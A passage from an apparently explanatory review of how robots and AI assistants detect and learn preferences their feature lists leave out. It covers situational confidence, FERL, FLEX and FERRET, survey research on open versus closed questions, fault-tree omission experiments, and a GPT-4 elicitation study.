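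The method requires an observer who already knows every relevant feature and the best action in each state, so it would not help a developer who had never thought of noise. A developer who knows that noise matters could use it to check whether an assistant ignores noise altogether or handles it carelessly, two faults that need different fixes.

### A formula for the mismatch

The ambulance problem is one case of a more general mismatch between how people and machines represent a situation. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, review more than 100 papers and propose a measure of how well the two match. In slightly simplified notation, it is

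alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λd

φ_H(s) lists the values of the person's features in situation s, and φ_R(s) lists the values of the robot's. The weights F approximate each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features. The first term is the smallest total error that any F can achieve. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each of the robot's d features, because irrelevant features can lead a robot to learn false patterns.

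Suppose four situations each contain a big white vehicle, and one of the vehicles is an ambulance. The person's feature is 1 for the ambulance and 0 for the others. The robot's only feature, "big white vehicle", is 1 in all four, so its best reconstruction is 0.25 every time. The total squared error is 3 × 0.25² + 0.75², or 0.75. An ambulance detector would reduce the error to 0 and add λ to the penalty, so it improves alignment if λ is less than 0.75. A detector for tree colour, which is unrelated to ambulances, would add λ to the penalty without reducing the error.

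Even a much more complicated F could not remove the original error, because it would receive the same input in all four situations. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to weighted sums so that a robot can learn it from a small amount of human input. Under this restriction, raw camera images can score badly even though they show the ambulance, because a robot would need a great deal of data to learn to pick it out. A short list of features is easier to learn from but may leave the ambulance out.

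Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to optimise this measure, because it requires the person's features in every situation, which nobody can observe directly. It also weights every situation equally, so failing to notice an ambulance counts no more than misjudging a harmless detail.

Other researchers have looked for indirect ways to learn the person's features. *What Matters to You?* (2023) defines a robot's representation as aligned with a person's if the robot and the person agree on which of two videos is more like a third. Asked whether an ambulance or a big white car is more like a fire engine, a person would probably choose the ambulance, while the agent would rate the two as equally similar. But this method reveals the mismatch only if someone includes an ambulance in the videos.

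In *CIVIL* (2025), people demonstrating a task use markers and spoken or written language to indicate what matters. The robot uses this information to filter what it sees, and can later perform variations of the task without the markers or language. This would suit someone who knows the robot should pay attention to a bowl, but they have to think of the bowl during the demonstration.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the robot instead adds, broadens or removes features when someone objects to what it does. Twelve participants each gave a series of five typed corrections to three systems. The researchers changed the objects between corrections, which exposed new mismatches. Participants rated the paper's system significantly better at understanding their intent than either of the others.

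However, the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the ideal movement next to the robot's. The study therefore tested whether people can describe a mismatch they are shown, which is easier than noticing one unaided. The system also cannot split a feature that is too broad, so it would have to add a new feature to distinguish ambulances from other big white vehicles.

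## A robot arm corrected about something it has no feature for

People can also object to what a robot does by pushing it. Bobu and colleagues open their 2020 paper with the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot can avoid hitting the table, but distance to the table isn't one of its features. Most methods assume that every push concerns a feature the robot has, so the robot adjusts the weights of whatever features the push happened to change.

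An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), shows how a missing feature can lead a robot to learn the wrong preference. A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has a feature for distance to the table and none for distance to people. Because the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table. The person then has to correct the cup's height as well as the arm's distance from their body.

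### Letting the robot doubt all its hypotheses

The robot predicts what a person will do with the formula

P(movement) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

The cost is the weighted sum of features under one hypothesis, and β is how closely the robot expects the person to follow that hypothesis. If β is 0, every movement is equally likely, and if it is high, the person almost always picks the movement with the lowest cost. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β, which they call situational confidence, along with the weights. The estimate is high when some hypothesis explains what the person did and near 0 when none does.

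Suppose the robot has two hypotheses: the person wants the cup near the table, or the person wants it away from the laptop. The arm can take three paths.

| Path | Cost if the table matters | Cost if the laptop matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low, over the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| High, around the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Middle height, over the laptop | 0.5 | 1 |

The person wants the cup away from their body, so they push the arm onto the third path. With a fixed β of 5, this path has a probability of 7.5% under the table hypothesis and 0.7% under the laptop hypothesis. The push is unlikely under both, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. If they started out equally likely, the robot now assigns a 92% probability to the table hypothesis.

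Now suppose β could be 5 or 0.1, with equal probability at first. At 0.1, the third path has a probability of about 33% under the table hypothesis and 32% under the laptop hypothesis. The robot's beliefs after the push are:

| Hypothesis | β = 5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table matters | 10% | 45% |
| Laptop matters | 1% | 44% |

The robot assigns 89% probability to the low value of β, and its probability that the table matters rises only from 50% to 55%. If the person had pushed the arm onto the low path, as the table hypothesis predicts, that probability would have risen to 79%.

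A robot with low confidence can ignore the push and carry on, or it can stop and ask for clarification, which Bobu and colleagues suggest for tasks that a person and a robot do together. Their rule raises a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold under every hypothesis.

### Judging a push by its effort

This calculation is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm, so the paper uses a shortcut based on effort. A person who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm drops slightly, they probably want something else. The robot estimates β for each feature as

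β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, and u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount. The person can push in k dimensions, and λ is how much people mind the effort.

Take an arm that moves in a plane, so k is 2, and let λ be 1. Someone pushes it 3 units sideways and 1 unit down, so ‖u‖² is 10. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so ‖u\*‖² is 1 and β is 2 / (2 × 9), or 0.11. If the person instead pushes 1 unit down and only 0.3 units sideways, ‖u‖² is 1.09 and β is 11.1, a hundred times as high.

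The robot then converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, based on recorded pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. Suppose this probability is 10% for the sideways push and 90% for the downward one, and that a robot that trusted every push would raise the weight on closeness to the table by 0.5. The cautious robot raises it by about 0.05 after the sideways push and 0.45 after the downward one. (The full rule also considers how well the new path fits the robot's current weights.)

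### The same pushes with and without the feature

To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues recorded one push from each of 12 people. They asked each person to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot learned nothing at this stage. The researchers then analysed the recordings several times, giving the robot different sets of features, so that the same push concerned a feature the robot had in some analyses and lacked in others.

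The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature, and close to 0 when it didn't. Pushes about missing features also changed the robot's other features by a noticeable amount, and a robot that trusted every push would have learned from those changes. When the robot had the feature, β varied widely because some people pushed more precisely than others, so a single low value is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

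In the user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot had no feature for the problem, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up with significantly better movements than the one that treated every push as reliable. When the robot had the feature, there was no measurable difference between the two.

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot. But they rated the two robots about the same on whether they understood the task and completed it as participants wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle keeps the robot from learning something false about the table but leaves the cup tilted.

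### When the wrong feature fits

In a separate experiment, 12 people guided the arm by hand through a whole movement to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every hypothesis.

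The researchers then changed the person's starting position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that the laptop was what mattered. The same would happen with the grandmother's bowl from the coffee-carrying example if the bowl were beside the laptop, because a push away from the bowl would also move the arm away from the laptop. The robot would detect a problem only when the bowl was somewhere else.

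Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and it gets worse as the hypothesis space grows. For example, suppose pushes lie in a plane and a feature explains any push within 20 degrees of the line along which the feature changes. One feature then covers 80 of the 360 degrees, so it explains 22% of pushes in random directions. Four features with lines 45 degrees apart explain 89%. Adding features therefore leaves fewer missing features but makes them harder to detect.

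More pushes help if they are in different directions. The probability that one of the four features explains five independent pushes in random directions is only about 0.2%. But if the bowl and the laptop never move, the person will keep pushing in the same direction, and the robot will learn no more from five pushes than from one.

Confidence can also be low when no feature is missing. One of the robot's features added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural. Single demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, and the robot clearly identified the right feature only after combining all 12. The method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move.

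### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that only ignores corrections it can't explain never learns the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, FERL, in which the robot asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. It asks the person for feature traces, which are movements from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach distance to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

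A neural network learns to give each position of the arm a value for the new feature, written φ. The traces don't specify exact values, but the feature should always decrease along a trace. So the network learns from pairs of positions, using

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

for the probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′. The training loss is

loss = −Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s > s′) × P(s′ > s)]

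The first sum covers every pair of positions on the same trace, with s as the earlier one. A pair adds 0.40 to the loss if the network gives 0.9 to the earlier position and 0.2 to the later one, and 1.10 if those values are the wrong way round. The second sum covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces. It is smallest when the two positions in each pair have equal values, which puts all the traces on the same scale.

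A few traces provide a lot of training data. The traces in the main experiments averaged 39 positions, which make 741 pairs, so ten traces give the network more than 7,000 comparisons.

Once the network has learned the feature from the traces, the robot adds it to its list with a weight of 0. The robot then updates that weight using the earlier push that it couldn't explain, which shows that the person cares about the feature.

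The network can learn only features that depend on its inputs. In most of the experiments, the inputs were 27 coordinates giving the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. A person could teach the robot to avoid a bowl if the inputs included the bowl's position. But no number of traces could teach the laundry robot to be quiet while a baby slept unless its inputs changed when the baby fell asleep.

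### Traces or demonstrations

The usual alternative is to ask for demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network to infer a reward function from them. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with one such method in three tasks, each involving one important feature that the robot lacked: distance to a laptop, distance to the table, or distance to a person, who needed more room in front than at the sides. Someone familiar with the methods supplied the data and chose demonstrations to be as informative as possible.

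FERL's reward function was closer to the true one than the other method's in every task, however many traces or demonstrations the robot received. It improved with more traces, while the other method's did not clearly improve with up to ten demonstrations. FERL's rewards also led to better movements in tests with 100 randomly chosen start and end points.

One likely reason is that a good demonstration never goes over the laptop, where a trace starts, so it shows the robot little of what the person wants to avoid. Demonstrations also combine several preferences in one movement, and the robot has to work out which features matter and how to weigh them.

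FERL was less accurate for a more complicated feature that penalised passing between two objects. The network picked up accidental patterns and learned only the feature's general shape when it was given 27 coordinates, but it learned the details too when it was given just the nine it needed.

The user study took place in a simulator because of the pandemic. Twelve people used a cursor to drag the arm through ten traces for each of the three features. The features they taught were much closer to the true ones than untrained networks were, and not significantly worse than those taught by experts. Rewards learned from the participants' features and expert corrections still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

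These results show that people can teach a feature after someone tells them which one to teach. All the participants had technical backgrounds, practised on another feature first, and saw a picture of what the robot had learned. The study did not test whether people who had just pushed the arm would know what feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume they would, since a person must have had something in mind when pushing the arm. They add that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract for anyone to know how to trace.

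With FERL, false alarms also create more work for the user. If someone pushes the arm clumsily, the robot may ask them for ten traces of a feature it already has.

### Learning without a list of features

Another option is to give the robot no list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses neural networks to score the robot's situation directly. The robot makes slightly altered copies of each movement the person demonstrates or corrects, and trains the networks to score the person's version higher. It also learns from the person picking the better of two movements.

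They compared their method with FERL using a real arm and simulated people. When the robot knew every relevant feature, their method did as well as FERL in one task and worse in two. When one feature was missing, their method beat FERL in all three tasks, even though FERL received feature traces in addition to the 20 ordinary inputs each method got. The paper is inconsistent about the number of traces. It gives ten per missing feature when describing the procedure but attributes FERL's learning to the first four interactions when discussing the results.

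In another experiment, Mehta and Losey tested how a missing feature affects a robot that keeps asking questions. A method called DemPref learned from one demonstration and then asked each of 500 simulated people ten times to choose between two movements. DemPref beat the method without a list when it had all three relevant features. With one feature missing, its movements got worse as it received more answers, because it attributed each answer to the two features it had. The dinner assistant made the same mistake when the user chose the quiet restaurant.

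Having no feature list avoids this problem but creates others. Mehta and Losey's robot uses three networks trained on the same data, and asks the person for comparisons on which the networks' outputs differ. If all three fail to account for the bowl in the same way, their outputs won't differ over it, so the robot won't be prompted to ask about it. The robot also never detects that something is missing, so it can't tell the person it needs help. The networks still depend on their inputs, as FERL's do.

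However, the person has less to do. In a study with 15 people, each participant gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, and the whole process took about ten minutes. The robot learned to carry a cup near the table, to stay away from the user, or to scoop and pour. The study compared this method with three others, none of which was FERL. The robot moved better than it did with two of them in every task, and better than with all three when it had to stay away from the user.

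### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone drags the arm away from a laptop, it also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) therefore let the person move the objects instead of the arm. The arm repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. Since only the laptop has moved, its position must explain why the movement is now acceptable.

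The system, called FERRET, can learn from traces of either kind. The person works with a virtual arm and virtual objects, so a trace can start with the arm somewhere it shouldn't be without risking damage.

In the clearest test, a cup sat beside the laptop, and the arm had to avoid only the laptop. When the traces moved the arm, all the models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, instead of the laptop itself. When the traces moved the laptop, one version of FERRET learned roughly the right feature, two others avoided too wide an area, and FERL's original network could not connect the feature to the laptop. Moving the object should also separate the bowl from the laptop, since the bowl's owner could move the bowl without moving the laptop.

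FERRET can also represent properties that FERL's coordinates leave out, such as whether a cup is open. In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers supplied traces for both open and closed cups, and marked the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. FERL learned the same feature for both cups, while two versions of FERRET learned to ignore the laptop almost completely when the cup was closed.

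Designers still have to specify the types of object and their properties by hand. If those properties include "fragile" but not "belonged to my grandmother", the robot might learn to avoid every fragile object. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so it isn't yet known whether ordinary users would find it natural to move objects or know when to do it.

### Adding a feature in words

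*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a system that a person corrects by typing a sentence, which takes less effort than moving an arm ten times. FLEX starts with a check similar to situational confidence. A language model takes the correction and the current list of features and checks whether the list already covers what the person said. If it doesn't, the model proposes one new feature and writes a short program to calculate it.

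The researchers tested each type of edit separately in 105 trials. The model made a mistake in 8.6% of the trials when adding features, 5.7% when broadening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these mistakes were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes may have little effect on behaviour, given the full system's near-perfect scores in most of the grid-world tests.

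A sentence can identify a feature that a push leaves ambiguous. "Keep away from the bowl" would settle what the person meant even if the laptop were right beside the bowl. But the program can use only the objects and properties in the robot's description of the scene. FLEX also uses the sentence only to learn which features matter. If someone says "stay *even further* away from the laptop", it ignores "even further" and relies on demonstrations to learn how much distance matters.

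The table compares what each method requires from the person and what the robot gains.

| Method | What the person does | What the robot gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situational confidence | Pushes the arm | A sign that its features may be inadequate, but no new feature |
| FERL | Pushes the arm, then gives about ten traces per feature | A new feature based on positions |
| Mehta and Losey | Gives demonstrations, corrections and comparisons (six in the user study) | A reward function with no separate features |
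| FERRET | Moves the arm or the objects in a virtual scene | A new feature based on objects and their properties |
| FLEX | Types a correction and gives demonstrations | A new feature with a name and a program to calculate it |

FLEX requires the least effort from the person when the missing feature is easy to put into words. Traces may suit features that are easier to show, such as how much more room someone wants in front of them than at their sides. With FLEX, the person can also read the feature's name and object if the robot has misunderstood, whereas FERL's users needed a picture of the feature to check it.

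### Asking "what am I missing?"

The system computes expected information gain entirely from its own hypotheses, but situational confidence also depends on what the person did. The person's push reflects their real preferences, including any that the hypotheses leave out. The robot can compare the push with its predictions and detect that all of them were poor, without identifying the cause.

This gives the robot a reason to ask "what am I missing?" without having to name the feature, whereas ASQ can ask only about features on its list. A blind-spot map also comes from people's reactions, but it shows an agent where to ask for help and doesn't supply the missing feature.

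Low confidence works like a catch-all hypothesis, except that it makes a prediction. If β is near 0, the person's movements should look almost random to the robot, so a push that fits no hypothesis is evidence for a low β.

The robot must also be able to use the answer, unlike the dinner assistant, which could not use the user's comment about noise. FERL can use a trace because its network learns from positions rather than from the existing features. FLEX can use a sentence because a language model turns it into a program.

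All of this depends on the person acting in a way the robot can't explain. The dinner assistant has no reason to doubt its hypotheses while the user's answers fit them. Its remaining hypothesis does not predict that the user will cancel the booking at the cheap restaurant around the corner. If the user does cancel, the assistant could ask what was wrong, but it will already have made the booking.

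A robot arm may get its warning earlier, because someone watching can push it before the coffee spills. If nobody is watching, or if the arm never passes near the bowl, there is no push to explain. Changing the scene between tasks, as in the FLEX study, makes such pushes more likely. Bobu and colleagues say more work is needed on how a robot should seek out such varied input.

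## Open questions put to people

The robot arm has reason to ask what it is missing only after a push it can't explain, but an assistant that talks to people can ask in every conversation. After its questions about cost and distance, the dinner assistant could add "Is there anything else that matters to you?", and the user could reply that they need a quiet room. The assistant can ask this without any hypothesis about noise. But the user has to think of noise at that moment and consider it worth mentioning. Survey researchers and psychologists have been testing for decades how often people do that.

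### A list with the common answers missing

In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published experiments in which one group answered an open question in their own words and a comparable group chose from a fixed list. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes them. In the first experiment, the question was what people would most prefer in a job, and the list was a card with five options.

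| Answer | Group with the card | Group with the open question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Something not on the card | About 1% | Nearly 60% |

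The card lacked several common answers. In the open group, 17.0% named satisfaction or liking the job, 15.4% pleasant or enjoyable work, and 14.9% working conditions. Yet almost nobody who received the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

Many people whose own answer wasn't on the card probably picked the nearest option. In the open group, the answers about stimulating work, enjoyable work and satisfaction add up to 53.7%, which is close to the 59.1% who chose accomplishment from the card. But the card had nothing close to working conditions, so people who cared most about them had to choose something else. Each person saw only one version, so the results don't show how anyone would have answered the other.

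The card's wording discouraged other answers by limiting the question to which thing "on the list" people preferred. Explicitly offering another answer can change how people respond. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of people gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when "no opinion" was one of the choices. Allowing answers beyond the list is not always enough, however. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Those who heard five options could volunteer a different issue, but their answers still differed greatly from those of voters who heard no options.

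Schuman and Presser wrote new options based on what people had said in the open version and repeated the experiment twice, but the new list still covered only 58% of the open answers. A developer who builds a feature list from user interviews could easily leave out much of what users would mention in open answers.

Open questions also miss some things people care about. Only 1.8% of the open group mentioned promotion, compared with 17.2% who chose advancement from the card. Part of the difference may arise because people could give only one top preference and the open version allowed a wider range of answers. But income and job security kept their shares, so the wider range can't be the whole explanation. Some people seem to care about advancement but not think of it unprompted. Good Authority, a politics site, gives a similar example from a 1986 survey, in which only 1% of people named the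 invention of the computer when an open question asked what was most important.

Schuman did not conclude that open questions were better. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-constructed list of answers sometimes classifies people more accurately than their own words do. The polling blog Mystery Pollster quotes a 1987 article in which Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, after further experiments, advised researchers to stop trying to measure preferences "in an absolute sense". They recommended using survey questions only to track changes over time and differences between groups. A booking assistant can't follow that advice because it has to find out what one person wants this evening.

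### Half the diagram removed

A list can also make people less aware of what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. Some college students saw six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". Each student estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch they saw.

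The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If the students had taken this into account, those with the shorter diagrams would have moved the missing causes into "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results and a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" if nothing had been forgotten | Actual "other" |
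| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students with the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When the diagram omitted those branches, "other" grew by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of the 39. Students assigned most of the rest to the causes still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. The robot arm in the previous section has a similar error, since it attributes every push to one of the features it represents.

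Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But with the same branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. The mechanics still missed more than half of it, and the groups were small.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. A short list of concerns may therefore hide particular items and also make a person think there is less to worry about.

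*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may stretch the remaining labels to cover them (ambiguity), or people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Each explanation would call for a different change to a question. A user who doesn't think of noise needs a reminder of it. A user who stretches the labels needs clearer ones. A user who trusts the list too much needs to hear that it is incomplete, although the students did hear that and still underestimated "other".

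People know their own wishes better than most students know car engines, so a diner may do better than these participants. Still, an assistant that lists cost and distance and then adds "anything else?" uses roughly the format that worked badly here. Asking the open question before showing the list would be safer. This is an inference, since the experiments gave different versions to different people and did not vary the order within one conversation.

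### How to word an open question

An open question also limits the answers, because its wording directs attention. In September 2009, an internet poll asked each of 906 American adults one of several open questions, chosen at random. Of those asked about the most important problem facing the country today, about 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. Among those asked about the most serious problem facing the planet if left unchecked, global warming and the environment rose to the top, ScienceBlog reports. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) presents the research behind the report. A person can worry about jobs now and the climate later, but someone who read only the answers to the usual question, about the country, might conclude that hardly anyone cared about the environment.

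The same thing could happen with questions about a dinner. "What kind of restaurant would you like?" invites answers about food and price, while "What would spoil the evening?" seems more likely to bring up noise, stairs or a long wait. In a passage that Effortmark's *Book review* quotes, Schuman and Presser say they see no way to discover such subtle constraints without systematically comparing open and closed versions of a question. The review advises designers to interview users, test the questions, revise them and test again until the results are stable.

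Geer (1988) found in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* that almost everyone responds to open questions in political surveys, and that the few who don't respond seem uninterested in the topic rather than unable to put an answer into words. In a later experiment, Geer (1991) found in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that open answers on balance reflect people's important concerns, though neither study shows that the answers are complete.

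Interviewers can get fuller answers by giving people more time and encouragement. Kalton and Schuman describe work by Charles Cannell and colleagues on health surveys. The short version of one question was "What health problems have you had in the past year?" In the long version, the interviewer introduced the topic and said that everyone in the survey gets this question before asking it. The extra words added no content, but people reported more health problems. Cannell's team thought the longer wording gave people time to think and suggested that the question was important.

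The team also tried three other techniques together. They told people to think carefully and take their time, asked them to sign a promise to answer fully, and had interviewers comment on the answers. One comment was "You answered that quickly", and another reminded people how easy it is to forget things and invited them to think again. The combination increased the number of items people gave in answer to open questions by about a fifth. This gain is useful but small compared with the gaps in the experiments above, and the techniques made interviews longer. A chatbot could easily use the instructions and comments, though a signed promise seems excessive for a task like booking dinner.

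### GPT-4 as the interviewer

Unlike a person who writes a list of questions in advance, a language model can write each question after reading the previous answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this approach, which they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the model was GPT-4, but the study used that same model for three kinds of question and compared them with methods that don't use a chatbot interviewer, with 388 people across three domains. OPEN's researchers used GATE's open-ended questions as a comparison for their news recommender.

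The domains were choosing online articles, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding what counts as a valid email address. The email task is a small example of requirements elicitation, the work in software engineering of finding out what users need. Developers have to settle many details that users rarely think about, such as how long an address may be and whether it may contain a plus sign.

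GPT-4 questioned 241 of the participants, each in one of three ways:

- It asked open questions, such as what draws someone to the online communities they take part in.
- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health.
- It invented test cases, such as a particular article or email address, and asked for a verdict.

Another 86 participants wrote their own descriptions of their preferences. In the article domain, two further groups labelled existing articles, either selected at random or chosen to cover a range of topics. Most combinations of method and domain had 19 to 31 participants.

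After a conversation of up to five minutes, each person judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what the person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues measured how much this score had improved since the start of the conversation, and gave credit for improving early.

All three kinds of question improved GPT-4's predictions in all three domains, although in the email domain only the improvement from invented test cases was statistically significant. GATE did better than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons on the final score, and in seven of ten when speed was also counted. (The paper reports ten comparisons, although three methods in three domains would make nine.) Yes-or-no questions beat people's own descriptions in every domain, but the difference in the moral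 domain was not significant. Open questions did particularly well in the article domain, where they clearly beat labelling existing articles.

The gains were smaller, especially for open questions, and varied more on an alternative measure. This measure is based only on whether GPT-4 ranked the cases a person accepted above those they rejected, not on the exact probabilities.

So open questions were not the most reliable of the three. One reason may be that the yes-or-no questions were more open than they sound, because people could type whatever they liked. When GPT-4 asked whether to enforce a length limit on email addresses, one person gave a limit of 128 characters. When it asked whether stealing bread is ethical if you can afford it but the shop is closed, another said no because breaking in would damage the shop, which the question hadn't mentioned. A question that names one feature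 can therefore still let people add another. Schuman and Presser's experiment gave people a card of fixed answers, which left less room for such additions.

GATE's predictor, GPT-4, reads the whole transcript, so it could also use what participants added. OPEN's predictor accepts only choices between its ten features. One participant told GPT-4 that they dislike feeds that are "too generic". OPEN's list would have no place for this because it isn't a topic, but GPT-4 could in principle take it into account when judging an article.

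### Issues people hadn't considered

Li and colleagues also asked people how much the chatbot had brought up aspects of their preferences that they had not considered before. Ratings were higher for moral reasoning and email addresses than for articles. They attribute this difference to the trickier and less intuitive cases in those two domains, such as plus signs in email addresses.

These ratings show that some questions felt new, but not that the new issues mattered. People gave the ratings before they saw the test cases, and the study did not check whether the issues changed any of their later judgments. A question about an irrelevant detail could feel just as new as one about a need the person had forgotten.

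There is better evidence that people overestimate how fully they have described their preferences on their own. People who wrote descriptions rated how well they had covered their preferences on a scale from 1 to 7. After they saw the test cases, the average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral reasoning. People's descriptions of valid email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no description did, though Li and colleagues say this may be chance. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

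People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and generally easier, especially when they only had to give a verdict or say yes or no. This matters because a person tired of a conversation is unlikely to search their memory for one more concern.

The study doesn't show how GATE performs on unusual needs. The scores are averages over test cases that the researchers wrote or collected, so a need absent from those cases could not affect the scores. All the participants were English speakers from the United States, and the researchers told them not to ask the chatbot follow-up questions because it could not respond.

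### What an open question and a suggestion each reach

An open question lets a person add features that the model lacks. A suggestion from the model adds features that the person has overlooked. For the dinner booking, the possibilities are:

| | The model would suggest noise | The model would not suggest noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user thinks of noise unprompted | Either kind of question works | Only an open question works |
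| The user doesn't think of noise | Only a suggestion works | Neither works |

Using both kinds of question leaves only the bottom right cell, the features that both the user and the model miss. Its size depends on whether people and models overlook the same things. Suppose a user mentions half of what matters to them, roughly the share people listed when Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked for their objectives, and a model's suggestions cover 70% of what matters. If the omissions are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. But if the user fails to mention 80% of what the model leaves out, both miss 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The finance questions described earlier suggest that such overlap occurs, since neither the models nor two human annotators asked about how a company recognises revenue.

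Experts can also all overlook the same thing. Slovic and colleagues list several examples, including the DC-10 airliner. Its designers did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems, and several early flights failed as a result. If an interviewer had asked the designers what else could go wrong, they probably would not have mentioned the cargo hold.

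A user's silence after an open question is only weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Suppose that one user in twenty needs a quiet room, and that half of those users would say so when asked an open question. If a user doesn't mention noise, the probability that they need quiet falls from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 2.6%

With the losses used in the first section, a direct question about noise would still reduce the expected loss by about 2.3. That is more than the penalty of 1 for interrupting the user, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that treated silence about noise as indifference would skip the question. The assistant can do this calculation only if it represents noise. If it doesn't, it could have learned that noise matters only from the user's answer to the open question.

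People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention, such as that the restaurant should be open or that the table should be indoors in January. They have no reason to think that the assistant doesn't know these things. Kalton and Schuman describe a similar problem with a British census, where a check found that one householder in six had given the wrong number of rooms. This was mainly because people already knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and ignored the official one. Someone who asks for "a quiet place" may likewise take their own idea of quiet for granted, and another open question won't necessarily reveal it.

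### Giving people something to react to

People who can't list what matters to them often recognise it when they see it. Survey researchers use this in aided recall, where the interviewer provides cues such as a list of newspapers or of last night's television programmes. Kalton and Schuman report that people remember more activities with these cues, though some of the increase may come from people misdating older events as recent. Participants in Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin's sweater study also needed examples or explanations before they could state some of their preferences.

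GATE's invented test cases work partly as cues of this kind. GPT-4 was instructed to make each case address different aspects from the earlier ones. In one case, a person considers stealing bread from a large company to feed their family. A participant answered that this would be fine but that stealing to get back at the company would not. The case led them to distinguish between motives, which GPT-4 hadn't asked about. The fall in people's coverage ratings after they saw the test cases also supports this, because real cases showed them gaps they hadn't noticed while writing.

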